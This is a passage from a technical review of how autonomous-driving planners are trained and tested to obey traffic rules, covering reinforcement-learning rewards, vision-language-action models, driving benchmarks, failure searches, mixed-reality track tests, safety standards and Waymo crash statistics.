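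Reinforcement learning can encode a rule as a reward or penalty. A car can avoid most violations by standing still, so the reward in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises needless stops as much as it rewards correct ones. It also penalises violations strongly. Rewards based on distance still didn't make the car comply consistently, so the researchers added a "virtual leader", an imaginary vehicle ahead, to make it stop more reliably.

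A related method trains the network on pairs of trajectories, one marked as better than the other. Yang and colleagues describe DriveDPO, which builds these pairs using similarity to human driving and a rule-based safety score. The safety score is meant to rule out trajectories that look human but are unsafe.

A filter leaves the network unchanged. The network proposes several trajectories, a separate program scores them, and the vehicle follows the one with the highest score. Engineers can change the filter's rules without retraining the network. However, the filter can only choose among the trajectories it receives. If the network has never learned to stop for a police officer, all of its trajectories may go through the junction, and the vehicle then needs some other way to stop.

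Finally, developers can give a rule as text to a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes in images and words and outputs driving actions. Yu and colleagues describe reasoning in which a system looks up the right-of-way regulation for a junction without signals and applies it to the scene. When the law changes, developers could then edit a document instead of retraining a network. But when Song and colleagues removed the written reasoning in their experiments, the plan barely changed, so a model may produce the right text without using it to drive.

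### A rulebook as a reward

In an early experiment, Qin (2023) trained a simulated car to drive round an object blocking its lane, a case where the right behaviour is to break a rule briefly. The work was a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*. Qin used the CARLA simulator, images from a camera above the road, and DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that builds an internal model of the surroundings and trains the car inside it.

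Each of the 1,000 scenarios had an 80-metre path with an obstacle at a random point. Qin used 800 for training and 200 for evaluation. The car practised on clear roads for 3,000 steps before it encountered obstacles. At each step, the planner chose how far to the side the car should be after four seconds, and a separate controller followed the resulting trajectory at a roughly constant speed.

The rulebook had three rules. Avoiding collisions ranked highest, and staying in the lane and staying on the road ranked equally below it. The penalty for leaving the lane was the distance driven multiplied by the sideways offset. Driving 20 metres at an offset of 3.5 metres, one lane width, would therefore lose 70 points, more than the 60 points earned for reaching the end of the path in the correct lane. The rulebook reduced this penalty to a tenth when a trajectory started or ended within 10 metres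 of the obstacle, so the same detour lost 7 points and became worthwhile.

This is a weighted sum whose weights change near an obstacle. It expresses an exception, though not a strict priority order, and the planner learned to use it. After enough training, the car completed more than 70 per cent of evaluation runs. In successful runs it typically left its lane, passed the obstacle and returned. When the obstacle was close to the roadside, the car sometimes got past without breaking any rule.

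Planning whole trajectories produced most of the improvement, and adding the rulebook then improved performance further. Planners that controlled steering and acceleration directly almost never finished, with or without the rulebook. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the work, reports that adding only the rulebook had no clear influence.

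In most failures, the car returned to its lane too early and hit the obstacle. In others, it changed lanes too late, or left the road and hit something beside it. Qin suggests improving how the car judges an obstacle's position and size. The reward may also have contributed, because the full penalty for being out of the lane applied again soon after the obstacle.

The planner also never had to judge whether an exception applied, which is the hardest part of the decision, because the simulator used the obstacle's true location to activate the exception. The planner couldn't choose to wait either, because it controlled only the car's sideways position, and staying in the fully blocked lane meant a collision. A taxi behind a double-parked truck has to decide whether the truck is about to leave and whether the oncoming lane is clear. Qin's car had a much simpler problem, driving at 20 to 30 km/h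 with a fixed 10-metre activation range.

### Three rules from the Highway Code

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) applied written rules to a much newer kind of planner. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters, to output throttle, steering and a short explanation. Its inputs were a front-camera image, a text description of the car's state and a navigation instruction.

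The demonstrations came from an automated driver in CARLA, not from people. This program followed a planned route, controlled its speed, and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. The researchers trained and validated the model on about 20,000 of the resulting images and tested it on about 3,600 others.

They then turned parts of the United Kingdom's Highway Code into three checks:

- **Safe speed.** Road layout, other road users, weather and visibility each set a limit, and the lowest one applies.
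- **Following distance.** The required gap is a normal stopping distance multiplied by the largest of several factors, such as one for road conditions.
- **Giving way.** If a pedestrian is crossing or waiting to cross a road that the car is turning into, for example, the car must begin to slow down.

A second vision-language model, whose parameters stayed fixed, converted each image into statements such as "the road is wet" or "a pedestrian is present". A logic program used these to determine which rules applied. A simple motion model estimated the car's state a moment after each proposed action, and the checks determined whether the action complied.

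After imitation alone, the planner obeyed the speed rule in every test on clear and wet roads, but in only 43.6 per cent of tests on icy roads. It never slowed down as required in the give-way cases with pedestrians and children.

| Check | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, clear or wet road | 100% | 100% |
| Speed, poor visibility | 98.4% | 100% |
| Speed, icy road | 43.6% | 100% |
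| Following distance | 75–87%, depending on conditions | About 2–4 points higher |
| Giving way to pedestrians and children | 0% | 86–100%, depending on the method |

The averages largely hid these failures. After imitation, the planner's overall pass rate was 92.9 per cent because most checks concerned ordinary driving. A company that looked only at this rate could have missed that the car never gave way.

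### Did the demonstrations break the rules?

Dagda and colleagues attribute the result on ice to the demonstrations. They argue that the planner learned to match the expert, but that the expert didn't always follow the traffic rules. If so, more recordings of the same kind would not have helped, because the planner would only have learned to copy the violations more accurately.

The description of the automated driver supports this explanation, since it includes reactions to red lights and obstacles ahead but not slowing down for ice or for someone waiting at the kerb. Recordings of human drivers could have a similar problem, judging by the German motorway data.

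However, the planner trained by imitation was a poor copy of the expert, so some of its violations may also have come from bad copying. Its throttle differed from the expert's by 47 per cent on average, presumably of the full range, compared with only 19 to 21 per cent after reinforcement learning. The paper does not report how often the automated driver itself broke the rules under the same three checks.

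The icy roads are also puzzling, because Dagda and colleagues say that they collected data in clear and rainy weather and don't mention ice. A vision-language model labeled the roads "icy" from the images, and it may have mistaken some wet roads for icy ones. If so, the planner's speed on those roads might have been reasonable, and the later improvement would show that the planner had learned to satisfy a mistaken label.

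### How reinforcement learning changed the planner

The second stage of training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The planner proposed four actions for each image, and training made the actions with rewards above the average for that image more likely and the others less likely.

An action scored +1 for each applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for each one it broke. Its reward was the average of these scores, plus 0.05 times the share of rules satisfied, minus the squared difference between the action and the expert's action. The researchers included the last term so that the planner would still drive roughly like the expert.

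Suppose a pedestrian is waiting to cross, the speed and give-way rules apply, and the expert uses a throttle of 0.5. All four proposals satisfy the speed rule and steer like the expert, but only the two with the lowest throttle slow the car enough to satisfy the give-way rule.

| Throttle | Rule score with bonus | Penalty for differing from expert | Reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
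| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | −0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.015 | −0.42 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.89 | +0.46 |
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.37 |

The exact copy of the expert gets a low reward because it breaks a rule. Training therefore moves the planner towards a throttle of 0.1, the smallest change that satisfies both rules. Satisfying another rule always outweighs the penalty for changing the throttle when one or two rules are active, but when all three are active, the penalty can be larger if the throttle has to change by more than about 83 per cent of its range.

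Standard GRPO also divides the last column by the spread of the rewards in the group. As a result, a trivial difference between four lawful actions can influence training as much as a difference between obeying and breaking a rule. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division. It also omits a penalty that keeps the planner close to how it behaved after imitation training, when it never gave way. Either change might explain why Dr. GRPO did better, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

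Dagda and colleagues trained planners with three versions of reinforcement learning, and all three planners complied fully with the speed rule, including on ice. Only the one trained with Dr. GRPO complied fully with the rule on giving way, while the other two reached roughly 86 to 90 per cent. None fully learned the following-distance rule. The researchers think this is because the necessary gap keeps changing with the behaviour of other vehicles, whereas giving way starts with a single decision to slow down. The best version raised the overall pass rate from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent, but the differences among the three were smaller than the variation between training runs.

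To find out what each rule contributed, Dagda and colleagues retrained the best version with one rule at a time removed from the reward. Give-way violations rose from zero to 6.1 per cent without the give-way rule. With that rule still in the reward, they also rose to 5.4 per cent without the speed rule and 4.4 per cent without the distance rule. The researchers conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers, but the three rules evidently interacted more than this implies. The researchers never removed all three while keeping the extra training, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from better imitation.

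### When the reward is also the test

The same checks provided both the training reward and the test score. Full compliance on new images therefore shows that the planner learned to satisfy those checks in scenes it had not trained on. It doesn't show that the checks correctly represent the Highway Code, or that the planner would do well on a different test of safe driving.

For example, the give-way check tests whether the car begins to slow down, not whether it stops in time or was already slow enough. The planner with the best score also braked more in general. On straight sections it braked 38.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the other two versions, and accelerated only 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 10. Some of that braking was presumably necessary, but the reward had no term for completing the trip or for needless stops, so an overcautious planner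 could score very well.

Because training and testing share the same checks, the test also misses errors in perception. If the fixed vision-language model fails to detect a child at the kerb, the give-way rule does not apply in training or in the test, so a car that drives on is not penalised. A fair test would use the simulator's record of where the child was. CARLA provides this information, so the improvement would be easy to make.

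Finally, the reward covered only the driving action, not the written explanation. The planner had learned during imitation to describe the scene, analyse it and state what the car should do, but the second stage did not reward it for keeping the explanation consistent with the action. The improvement therefore supports using rules as rewards, but provides little evidence that the planner reasons over rules in words.

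### Waymo's account of its own planner

Waymo says it combines several of these methods. It trains its planner with rewards and penalties in simulation. It also uses a program called the Critic to find poor driving in its records of real trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the planner on them, tests the changes in simulation and adds them to its vehicles once the changes pass its safety review.

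This partly addresses the problem of flawed demonstrations. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but says its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual data. A fleet that learned only from its own driving would repeat its mistakes, so the Critic has to detect them. Waymo says the Critic checks for violations of traffic law, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking.

Waymo argues that without a good critic, the planner would risk "grading its own homework". But the planner, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, much as the reward and the test did in Dagda and colleagues' study. If that model doesn't recognise an unusual hand signal, the planner may ignore it and the Critic may fail to flag the mistake.

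The onboard layer that checks each trajectory is a separate safeguard, which Waymo calls a "hard backstop". The company also describes this layer as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning, so it can't be only a list of formulas that an outsider could read and verify. Waymo doesn't report in its posts how often the layer rejects a trajectory or how often it wrongly accepts one, so the posts are better evidence of how the system is designed than of how well it works.

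In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues that competitors take a risk by relying on single end-to-end systems. He says even the best AI models still hallucinate, and a car can't undo a mistake by reloading. The argument is sound, though it also suits Waymo, whose product has the extra layer. NVIDIA's effort to make Alpamayo-R1's explanations match its trajectories would help engineers understand a violation, but an explanation can match a trajectory even when the manoeuvre is illegal.

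### Written rules or learned behaviour

The experiments support written rules most clearly where the duty is simple and missing from the demonstrations. A written speed limit for icy roads changed the planner's speed there without anyone having to collect thousands of examples of careful driving on ice. An engineer can also check and correct that limit directly, whereas a bad habit learned from recordings may go unnoticed until someone tests for it.

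People who favour learning object that written rules don't scale, because the list of exceptions never ends and every rule takes work. Dagda and colleagues analysed the Highway Code by hand to produce three checks, and Qin had to set each rule's weight by intuition and trial and error. Yang and colleagues add that fixed rules often miss qualities that depend on other people, such as yielding at the right moment. A network can learn such timing from examples or from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories.

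This objection seems right about the finer points of driving but less convincing about basic duties. The planner trained by imitation failed to begin slowing down at all, rather than giving way slightly too late, and a crude rule corrected much of that. It would be sensible to use written rules for duties with a clear trigger and learning for how to carry them out.

In Qin's experiments and those of Dagda and colleagues, the planner was trained with the rules, but nothing checked its actions against them afterwards. A reward in training makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, while a filter can block a violation on the road if it receives the right facts. Using both seems better than relying on either alone, because a planner that has learned the rule will give the filter more lawful trajectories to choose from.

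### From recorded images to a moving car

Dagda and colleagues tested their planner on recorded images, so the actions it predicted for the next five time steps never changed what the camera recorded next. In real driving, a car that brakes a little late is closer to the pedestrian in the next image and has to brake harder. A car that brakes without reason may then have another vehicle close behind it. Yang and colleagues warn that small errors can compound in this way until the vehicle leaves the drivable area. In Qin's test, the car's actions did affect the situations it faced next, which makes her success rate more informative about driving, though only on a short path at low speed.

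The simulated icy road also differs from a real one because the motion model that projected each action leaves out tyre slip, the main danger on ice. The check could therefore show that the planner chose a speed below the limit for ice, but not that the car could stop or steer at that speed.

Dagda and colleagues say they don't know how well their results transfer to real roads. They plan to let the planner drive in the simulator next, which would test whether it can keep following the rules while its own actions change the scene. To test whether it follows the rules on real roads, researchers would also need real camera images, real tyres, and a compliance check that doesn't make the same mistakes as the planner.

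## Tests in simulation and on staged roads

Dagda and colleagues tested their planner on recorded images, so a bad action never led to a worse situation. More realistic tests let the vehicle's actions affect what happens next, either in a simulator or with a real car on a closed road. But each of these tests is slower and more expensive, so engineers can try fewer situations and have to choose them more carefully.

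### Replaying recorded drives

In a replay test, a planner receives sensor data from a past trip and proposes a trajectory. Software then compares the proposal with what the driver did, or with what experts consider good driving. Replay tests are cheap and safe, and they use real camera images.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a replay test that Waymo built from rare situations. When the researchers applied their selection method to 6.4 million miles of driving, software flagged about 0.1 per cent as potentially unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of that. The dataset contains 4,021 clips. Its selection criteria include road closures, uniformed people directing traffic at roadworks, and emergency vehicles blocking the road.

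Experts rated three possible trajectories for each test situation from 0 to 10. A planner's proposal gets the rating r of the trajectory it matches, reduced if the match is poor:

score = r · 0.1^(e − 1) if e is greater than 1, and r otherwise.

Here e is the distance between the two trajectories divided by a tolerance. Three seconds ahead, at speeds above about 40 km/h, the tolerance is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to the side. A proposal 1.2 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 10 therefore gets 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and can't fall below 4.

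The 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. Waymo ranks entries by their average over 11 types of situation, so a common type can't dominate the result. (According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is holding no formal contest in 2026 but still accepts entries.)

These scores provide little information about obedience to traffic rules. The experts started from 10 points and deducted 2 if a trajectory broke the law, so an illegal trajectory with no other faults would normally get 8, about the same as the best entry's average.

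Like Dagda and colleagues' test, a replay test can't show how errors build up, and nobody in the recording reacts to a mistake.

### Closed-loop benchmarks

In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change what happens next. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) calls Bench2Drive the dominant benchmark of this kind. It has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, each built around one difficult event. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the success rate as the share of routes that a car completes in time without a traffic violation. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations.

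Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, report one of the best recent results. They trained a vision-language-action model on expert driving, then improved it with reinforcement learning in 64 simulators at once. The model succeeded on 69.5 per cent of routes, barely more than the 69.1 per cent they list for an earlier model, HiP-AD. On routes that test traffic signs, it succeeded 69.8 per cent of the time, well below SimLingo's 82.5 per cent.

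They also tested routes of one to two kilometres with 5 to 21 dangerous events each. Their model completed 25 per cent of these successfully, and six models without the extra training completed none. Some decline is unsurprising, because a car that gets through one event 69.5 per cent of the time would get through five in a row only 16 per cent of the time if the events were independent.

Unusual events cause a further drop. Gerstenecker and colleagues report driving scores out of 100 for the same models on Bench2Drive and on their own paired routes.

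| Model | Bench2Drive | Paired routes, familiar event | Paired routes, unusual event |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (exact object positions) | 92.4 | 87.8 | 73.3 |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 82.6 | 71.7 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 83.3 | 75.4 |
| Orion | 77.8 | 53.0 | 51.2 |

Orion's score fell by nearly 25 points even before it encountered anything unusual. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on the same scenarios used in a benchmark, so a high Bench2Drive score may partly reflect memorisation.

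In the most extreme case, a wall blocked the whole road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models all failed completely. One of them, TransFuser++, failed to react even though it has lidar, which a printed picture shouldn't fool.

A benchmark can also record a violation for fairly harmless behaviour. When Gerstenecker and colleagues put snow or stickers on stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6 to 33 per cent of scenarios. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counted as a violation.

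### What a driving score can hide

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller, which turns a model's trajectory into steering, sometimes steered towards the next point on the route instead of following the trajectory. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames.

They switched this feature off and reran two well-known models on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20, while VAD's stayed at 52. They also tested a dummy program that ignored every sensor, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered along the route. It scored 49, so a score of about 50 on these routes is little evidence that a model can drive.

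The benchmark's comfort score had a similar flaw. It counted comfortable seconds, including seconds when the car stood still, so the models that got stuck most often ranked as most comfortable. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed most of this effect by measuring comfort per metre driven.

A more serious problem in abnormal conditions is that a car can earn points by pushing past an obstacle. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, placed two parked cars in CARLA and narrowed the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. They classified the four narrowest gaps as blocked, because a car 1.84 metres wide couldn't pass with a reasonable margin. SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 of its runs at these widths and averaged 52 points. Three other systems stopped every time and averaged 38 to 41.

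An engineer who tuned a planner to maximise this score could end up teaching it to drive through a barrier. Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, which they call decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ · (share of passable cases with a clean pass + share of blocked cases with a stop).

A car that always stops gets 0.5. The best learned system, TFv6, got 0.60. BridgeDrive got 0.26, even though its driving score was the fourth highest of the nine systems and versions compared.

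They also tested left turns across oncoming traffic. In 29 cases the gaps between oncoming cars were too short, so the right decision was to wait. TFv6 waited in 6 of them, BridgeDrive in 3 and the other learned systems in none. TransFuser++ had stopped at every blocked gap between parked cars but never waited for a gap in traffic. A company therefore can't assume that a vehicle that stops at a closed lane will also wait for oncoming traffic to clear before going round the closure.

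The simulator itself adds noise. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one run with identical settings, the driving score was sometimes 53.7 and sometimes 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision and then diverged. Because scores can vary this much, a single run can't show that one planner is better than another.

Finally, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a dataset of rare situations, describes a large gap between simulated and real sensor data. A planner might fail in CARLA because the rendering looks odd, or succeed because a simulated police officer is easier to recognise than a real one.

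### Testing traffic signs one by one

*TrafficSignBench* measures obedience to individual rules. It adds automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs to MetaDrive, a simulator that gives planners the positions of objects instead of camera images. Its rules come from the Russian traffic code. On average, 92 per cent of the signs have an equivalent in the other countries it compares that follow the same international convention.

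Some signs have the same effect or only end another sign's restriction, so the 34 signs produce 29 types of scenario. The researchers placed each type on 100 sections of Moscow's street map and made ten variants of each placement, which gave 29,000 scenarios. They kept 5,800 for testing.

The scenarios were built so that a planner couldn't comply by accident. If a sign forbids a turn, the forbidden turn is on the shortest route to the destination. If a sign requires the car to give way, a convoy arrives on the main road just as the car reaches the junction. With randomly placed traffic, the road might have been empty, in which case any planner would have passed.

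A planner succeeds only if it both obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The researchers tested 17 planners: eight standard ones, a version of each with built-in constraints for the sign being tested, and one fine-tuned on examples of lawful driving.

| Planner | Reached destination | Obeyed the sign and reached destination |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following model | 66.4% | 7.2% |
| CaRL | 73.7% | 2.9% |
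| PlanT 2.0 | 56.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT 2.0, fine-tuned | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| CaRL with built-in sign constraints | 81.3% | 80.0% |

CaRL reached its destination more often than any other standard planner but had the lowest combined score. The standard planners had no explicit access to the sign rules and had to rely on habits from training or on simple built-in behaviour, so the score doesn't mean that CaRL misread the signs. The shortest route also led the planners into a violation whenever the test concerned a forbidden turn or road. The low scores show that skill at ordinary driving doesn't produce obedience to signs, but not that the planners can't learn it.

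The fine-tuned planner did learn to use the signs. To check this, the researchers reran 580 scenes with each sign's identity removed, so that the planner received only an anonymous object beside the road. The combined score fell from 72.8 to 15.4 per cent. Compliance at pedestrian crossings stayed at 100 per cent, probably because the road markings and pedestrians gave the planner enough information.

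In most of its remaining failures, the planner obeyed the sign but did not reach the destination. This happened in 24.7 per cent of test runs, and it violated a sign in 3.4 per cent. The compliance rate alone would be misleading, because a car that crashes before a forbidden turn counts as having obeyed the sign. For one of the direction signs, the planner complied in every run but collided in 37.5 per cent of them.

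It performed worst where it had to respond to other road users. At pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, it obeyed the rule in about 81 per cent of the full set of test runs.

The benchmark leaves out most abnormal conditions. It gives planners exact sign information, so it doesn't test whether a camera can read a bent or dirty sign. Each scenario targets one rule, and the benchmark excludes rules that don't come from a sign. A planner could therefore get a perfect score without being tested on police officers, stopped school buses or contradictory signs.

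### Searching for failures

Benchmarks contain only the situations their designers chose. In a failure search, software looks for the situations in which a particular system does worst. For example, engineers might use one to find out when a taxi driving at 50 km/h would hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

1. They describe the scene with a few numbers that can vary. Here these might be the pedestrian's walking speed and the distance from the taxi at which the pedestrian steps out.
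2. They choose an objective, such as the smallest distance between the taxi and the pedestrian during the run. The robustness of a traffic rule would also work.
3. An optimiser looks for the lowest value. It might simulate 50 random combinations, keep the five closest calls and try small changes to each. If a pedestrian who steps out at 30 metres leaves 1.2 metres to spare, the optimiser might try 28 metres, find a gap of 0.4 metres, and then find a collision at 27.
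4. They discard impossible cases. If the taxi takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 19 metres to stop. The collision at 27 metres is a real failure, whereas no braking could prevent one at 10 metres.

To discard a case, engineers have to assume how the taxi should have been driving beforehand. At 30 km/h it would need 8.5 metres to stop, so a driver who had slowed to that speed beside the van could have avoided the pedestrian 10 metres ahead. If the engineers discard that case, they won't learn that the taxi passes parked vans too fast.

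Another way to filter out impossible cases is to check whether an expert program can solve them, as Gerstenecker and colleagues do. Bulat and colleagues found that this method can reject a passable road. They placed a vending machine at the edge of a lane and left at least 2.32 metres free, enough for the car to pass. The expert program hit the machine in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD got past cleanly in 20 of its 36.

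They measured the free width directly instead, and checked every object in the simulator before using it. Of 23 objects they considered for one set of tests, seven seemed suitable until they were checked, when they tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road. An optimiser that searches for collisions might find ones caused by such faults, and engineers could waste time fixing a planner when the problem was in the simulator.

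A search may find one collision without showing where the system's behaviour changes, so Bulat and colleagues varied one measurement at a time. TFv6 stopped trying to pass between the parked cars when the gap was narrower than about 2.82 metres, almost exactly the narrowest it could pass through cleanly. BridgeDrive had a similar limit, needing about 2.90 metres to pass cleanly, but it tried at every width.

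A failure search covers only the numbers that engineers chose to vary. If the simulated pedestrian always keeps walking, the search won't find a collision with one who stops and turns back. The search also concentrates on bad cases, so the share of its runs that end in a collision doesn't indicate how often collisions would happen on the road.

### Estimating how often failures happen

Importance sampling simulates rare events more often than they really occur, then corrects the results for the difference. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 of every 10,000 trips past a parked van, and the taxi hits the pedestrian in 20 per cent of those cases. The true collision rate is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or 2 per 100,000 trips. Engineers who simulated a million ordinary trips would expect only 20 collisions.

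They could instead make the pedestrian step out in half of all simulated trips. Each such trip is now 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each collision counts as only 1/5,000 of one. In 1,000 simulated trips, the pedestrian would step out about 500 times and the taxi would hit someone about 100 times. The estimate is

100 × (1/5,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002,

which is the true rate. Its typical error would be about 10 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need about five million trips to be as precise.

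The correction requires knowing how often the event really happens. If the estimate assumes that pedestrians step out once in 10,000 trips but they actually do so once in 1,000, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. Few companies are likely to have a reliable frequency for events like an officer waving traffic through a red light.

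The method can also miss failures in the cases that engineers didn't make more common. Suppose the taxi also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision on trips when nobody steps out. The 500 simulated trips of that kind would almost certainly contain no collision, and the estimate would be too low by a third.

Real traffic has many more variables than a single pedestrian. Every nearby driver makes a decision several times a second, and changing all those probabilities at once makes the corrections so uneven that a few runs can dominate the result. To address this, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these would matter most and to behave naturally otherwise. During training they removed the uneventful moments and joined up the critical ones, so the network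 learned only from informative data. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving.

Liu and Feng later generalised the reasoning behind this method in their work on the curse of rarity. In 2025, researchers from the same group released TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator for estimating crash rates and finding dangerous events that nobody specified in advance. All of these methods depend on a model of how people normally drive, and that model is least reliable in abnormal conditions because there are few recordings of them.

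### Real cars with staged traffic

Feng and colleagues also tested a real automated vehicle on closed tracks with simulated traffic around it, a method called mixed reality. The vehicle has real tyres, brakes and computing delays, but its collisions with virtual cars can't injure anyone. The main weakness is that a virtual car reflects no light or laser pulses. Unless engineers alter the sensor data, the vehicle has to receive the virtual car's position as a message, so the test skips perception.

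On a test track, engineers use physical props such as foam pedestrians and dummy cars on moving platforms. This tests the whole system, from sensors to brakes. But each run takes time to set up, so a track might provide dozens of results while a simulator provides millions. The props may also be easier or harder to recognise than real people and cars.

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* describes how Chinese researchers used mixed reality in a national competition to test whether vehicles obeyed the law. Twenty automated driving systems from leading research institutions drove on real roads with virtual traffic. The researchers designed 15 scenarios to provoke violations, based on urban situations in which human drivers often break the law. A computer in each vehicle's boot received data on the movements of the vehicle and the virtual traffic, and compared them with the legal requirements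 for that situation.

A language model had helped derive those requirements. The researchers divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and labelled each with the conditions in which it applies, such as "intersection" or "stop line". The system retrieved a provision only if all its conditions were present, and the language model then restated it as things the vehicle must or must not do.

The vehicles did badly:

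- More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to road users with priority. These included emergency vehicles, pedestrians at marked crossings, and oncoming traffic going straight on at junctions without signals.
- 85 per cent, or 17 of the 20, crossed lane markings illegally. Some crossed double solid yellow lines or changed lanes over solid white ones, and some kept driving on top of a dashed line.

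The researchers chose the scenarios to cause violations, so these figures aren't rates for everyday driving. They also don't describe commercial robotaxis, because the systems came from research institutions. Results for human drivers in the same 15 scenarios would be a useful comparison.

The method of deriving the requirements also made errors. In a separate test, about a quarter of the labels it assigned to legal provisions were wrong, although it missed only 5 per cent of the correct ones. The researchers say that experts confirmed all the results from the competition, so false alarms are unlikely, but it is less clear whether the experts also looked for violations that the monitor missed.

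The researchers infer that many systems represent other road users mainly as physical objects, without their legal priority. Such a system would treat an ambulance as a large box to avoid. This is plausible and fits Kapse's point that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a label. However, the monitor recorded only how the vehicles moved, not how their software worked. A system might represent an ambulance's priority correctly but predict the ambulance's speed badly or start braking too late.

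Researchers could test these explanations by replacing the ambulance with an ordinary van that moves in exactly the same way. A system that represents only objects would respond identically to both. The illegal lane changes need a separate explanation, because they involve road markings, not the priority of other road users.

### How test results support a safety argument

To show that a vehicle is safe enough to drive on public roads, a company has to connect its test results to the places and conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Several standards describe how to do this.

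ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, for example because a rule is missing or a sensor works poorly in low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. If a track test shows that a taxi doesn't respond to an officer's signals when the traffic light is green, the scenario changes from an unknown hazard to a known one. If the developers then correct the software and the taxi passes enough new tests, they can treat the scenario as known and no longer hazardous.

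Benchmarks and track tests are mostly useful for known scenarios. Developers need failure searches, random simulation and driving on real roads to find unknown ones. They can never show that no unknown hazards remain, so under the standard they instead argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The mileage formula shows why road driving alone is rarely enough to support that argument.

UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*. This is a structured argument in which evidence supports specific claims, which together support the conclusion that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard doesn't prescribe a pass mark or a number of test miles.

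For example, a company might claim that its taxi obeys police officers at junctions, and offer 10,000 simulated encounters and 50 on a track as evidence. An assessor should then ask whether the simulated officers moved like real ones. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' findings suggest also asking whether some part of the test software was helping the vehicle. If the simulator passed the officer's signal directly to the planner, the 10,000 encounters support only the claim that the taxi stops once it has recognised the signal.

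The company that writes a safety case chooses its claims and runs most of the tests, and it has an interest in a favourable conclusion. UL 4600 therefore calls for independent assessment. It also calls for companies to keep measuring whether their claims hold once the vehicles are on the road.

The United Nations' Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads where pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has also drafted a general regulation for automated driving systems and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of vehicles in service. The United States doesn't take part in the UN's system of vehicle approvals and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a robotaxi company there can start a service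 without passing a federal driving test.

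## Crash and violation records of deployed fleets

Much of the public evidence about driverless taxis comes from their use in service. Its advantage over simulations and staged tests is that the streets, sensors and police officers are all real. But nearly all the miles are driven in ordinary conditions, and the records cover crashes much better than traffic violations.

To compare crashes per mile in abnormal and ordinary conditions, researchers need the number of crashes and the miles driven in each. Crash reports usually give the light, the weather and the type of road, but companies rarely publish how far their vehicles drove in each condition. Fleet data can therefore show fairly well how safe a vehicle is on average, but not how safe it is in a particular abnormal condition.

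### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest comparison. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They count every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
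| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals come from a simple calculation that uses the crash counts and treats the human benchmark as exact. The last interval is wide because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected from human drivers.

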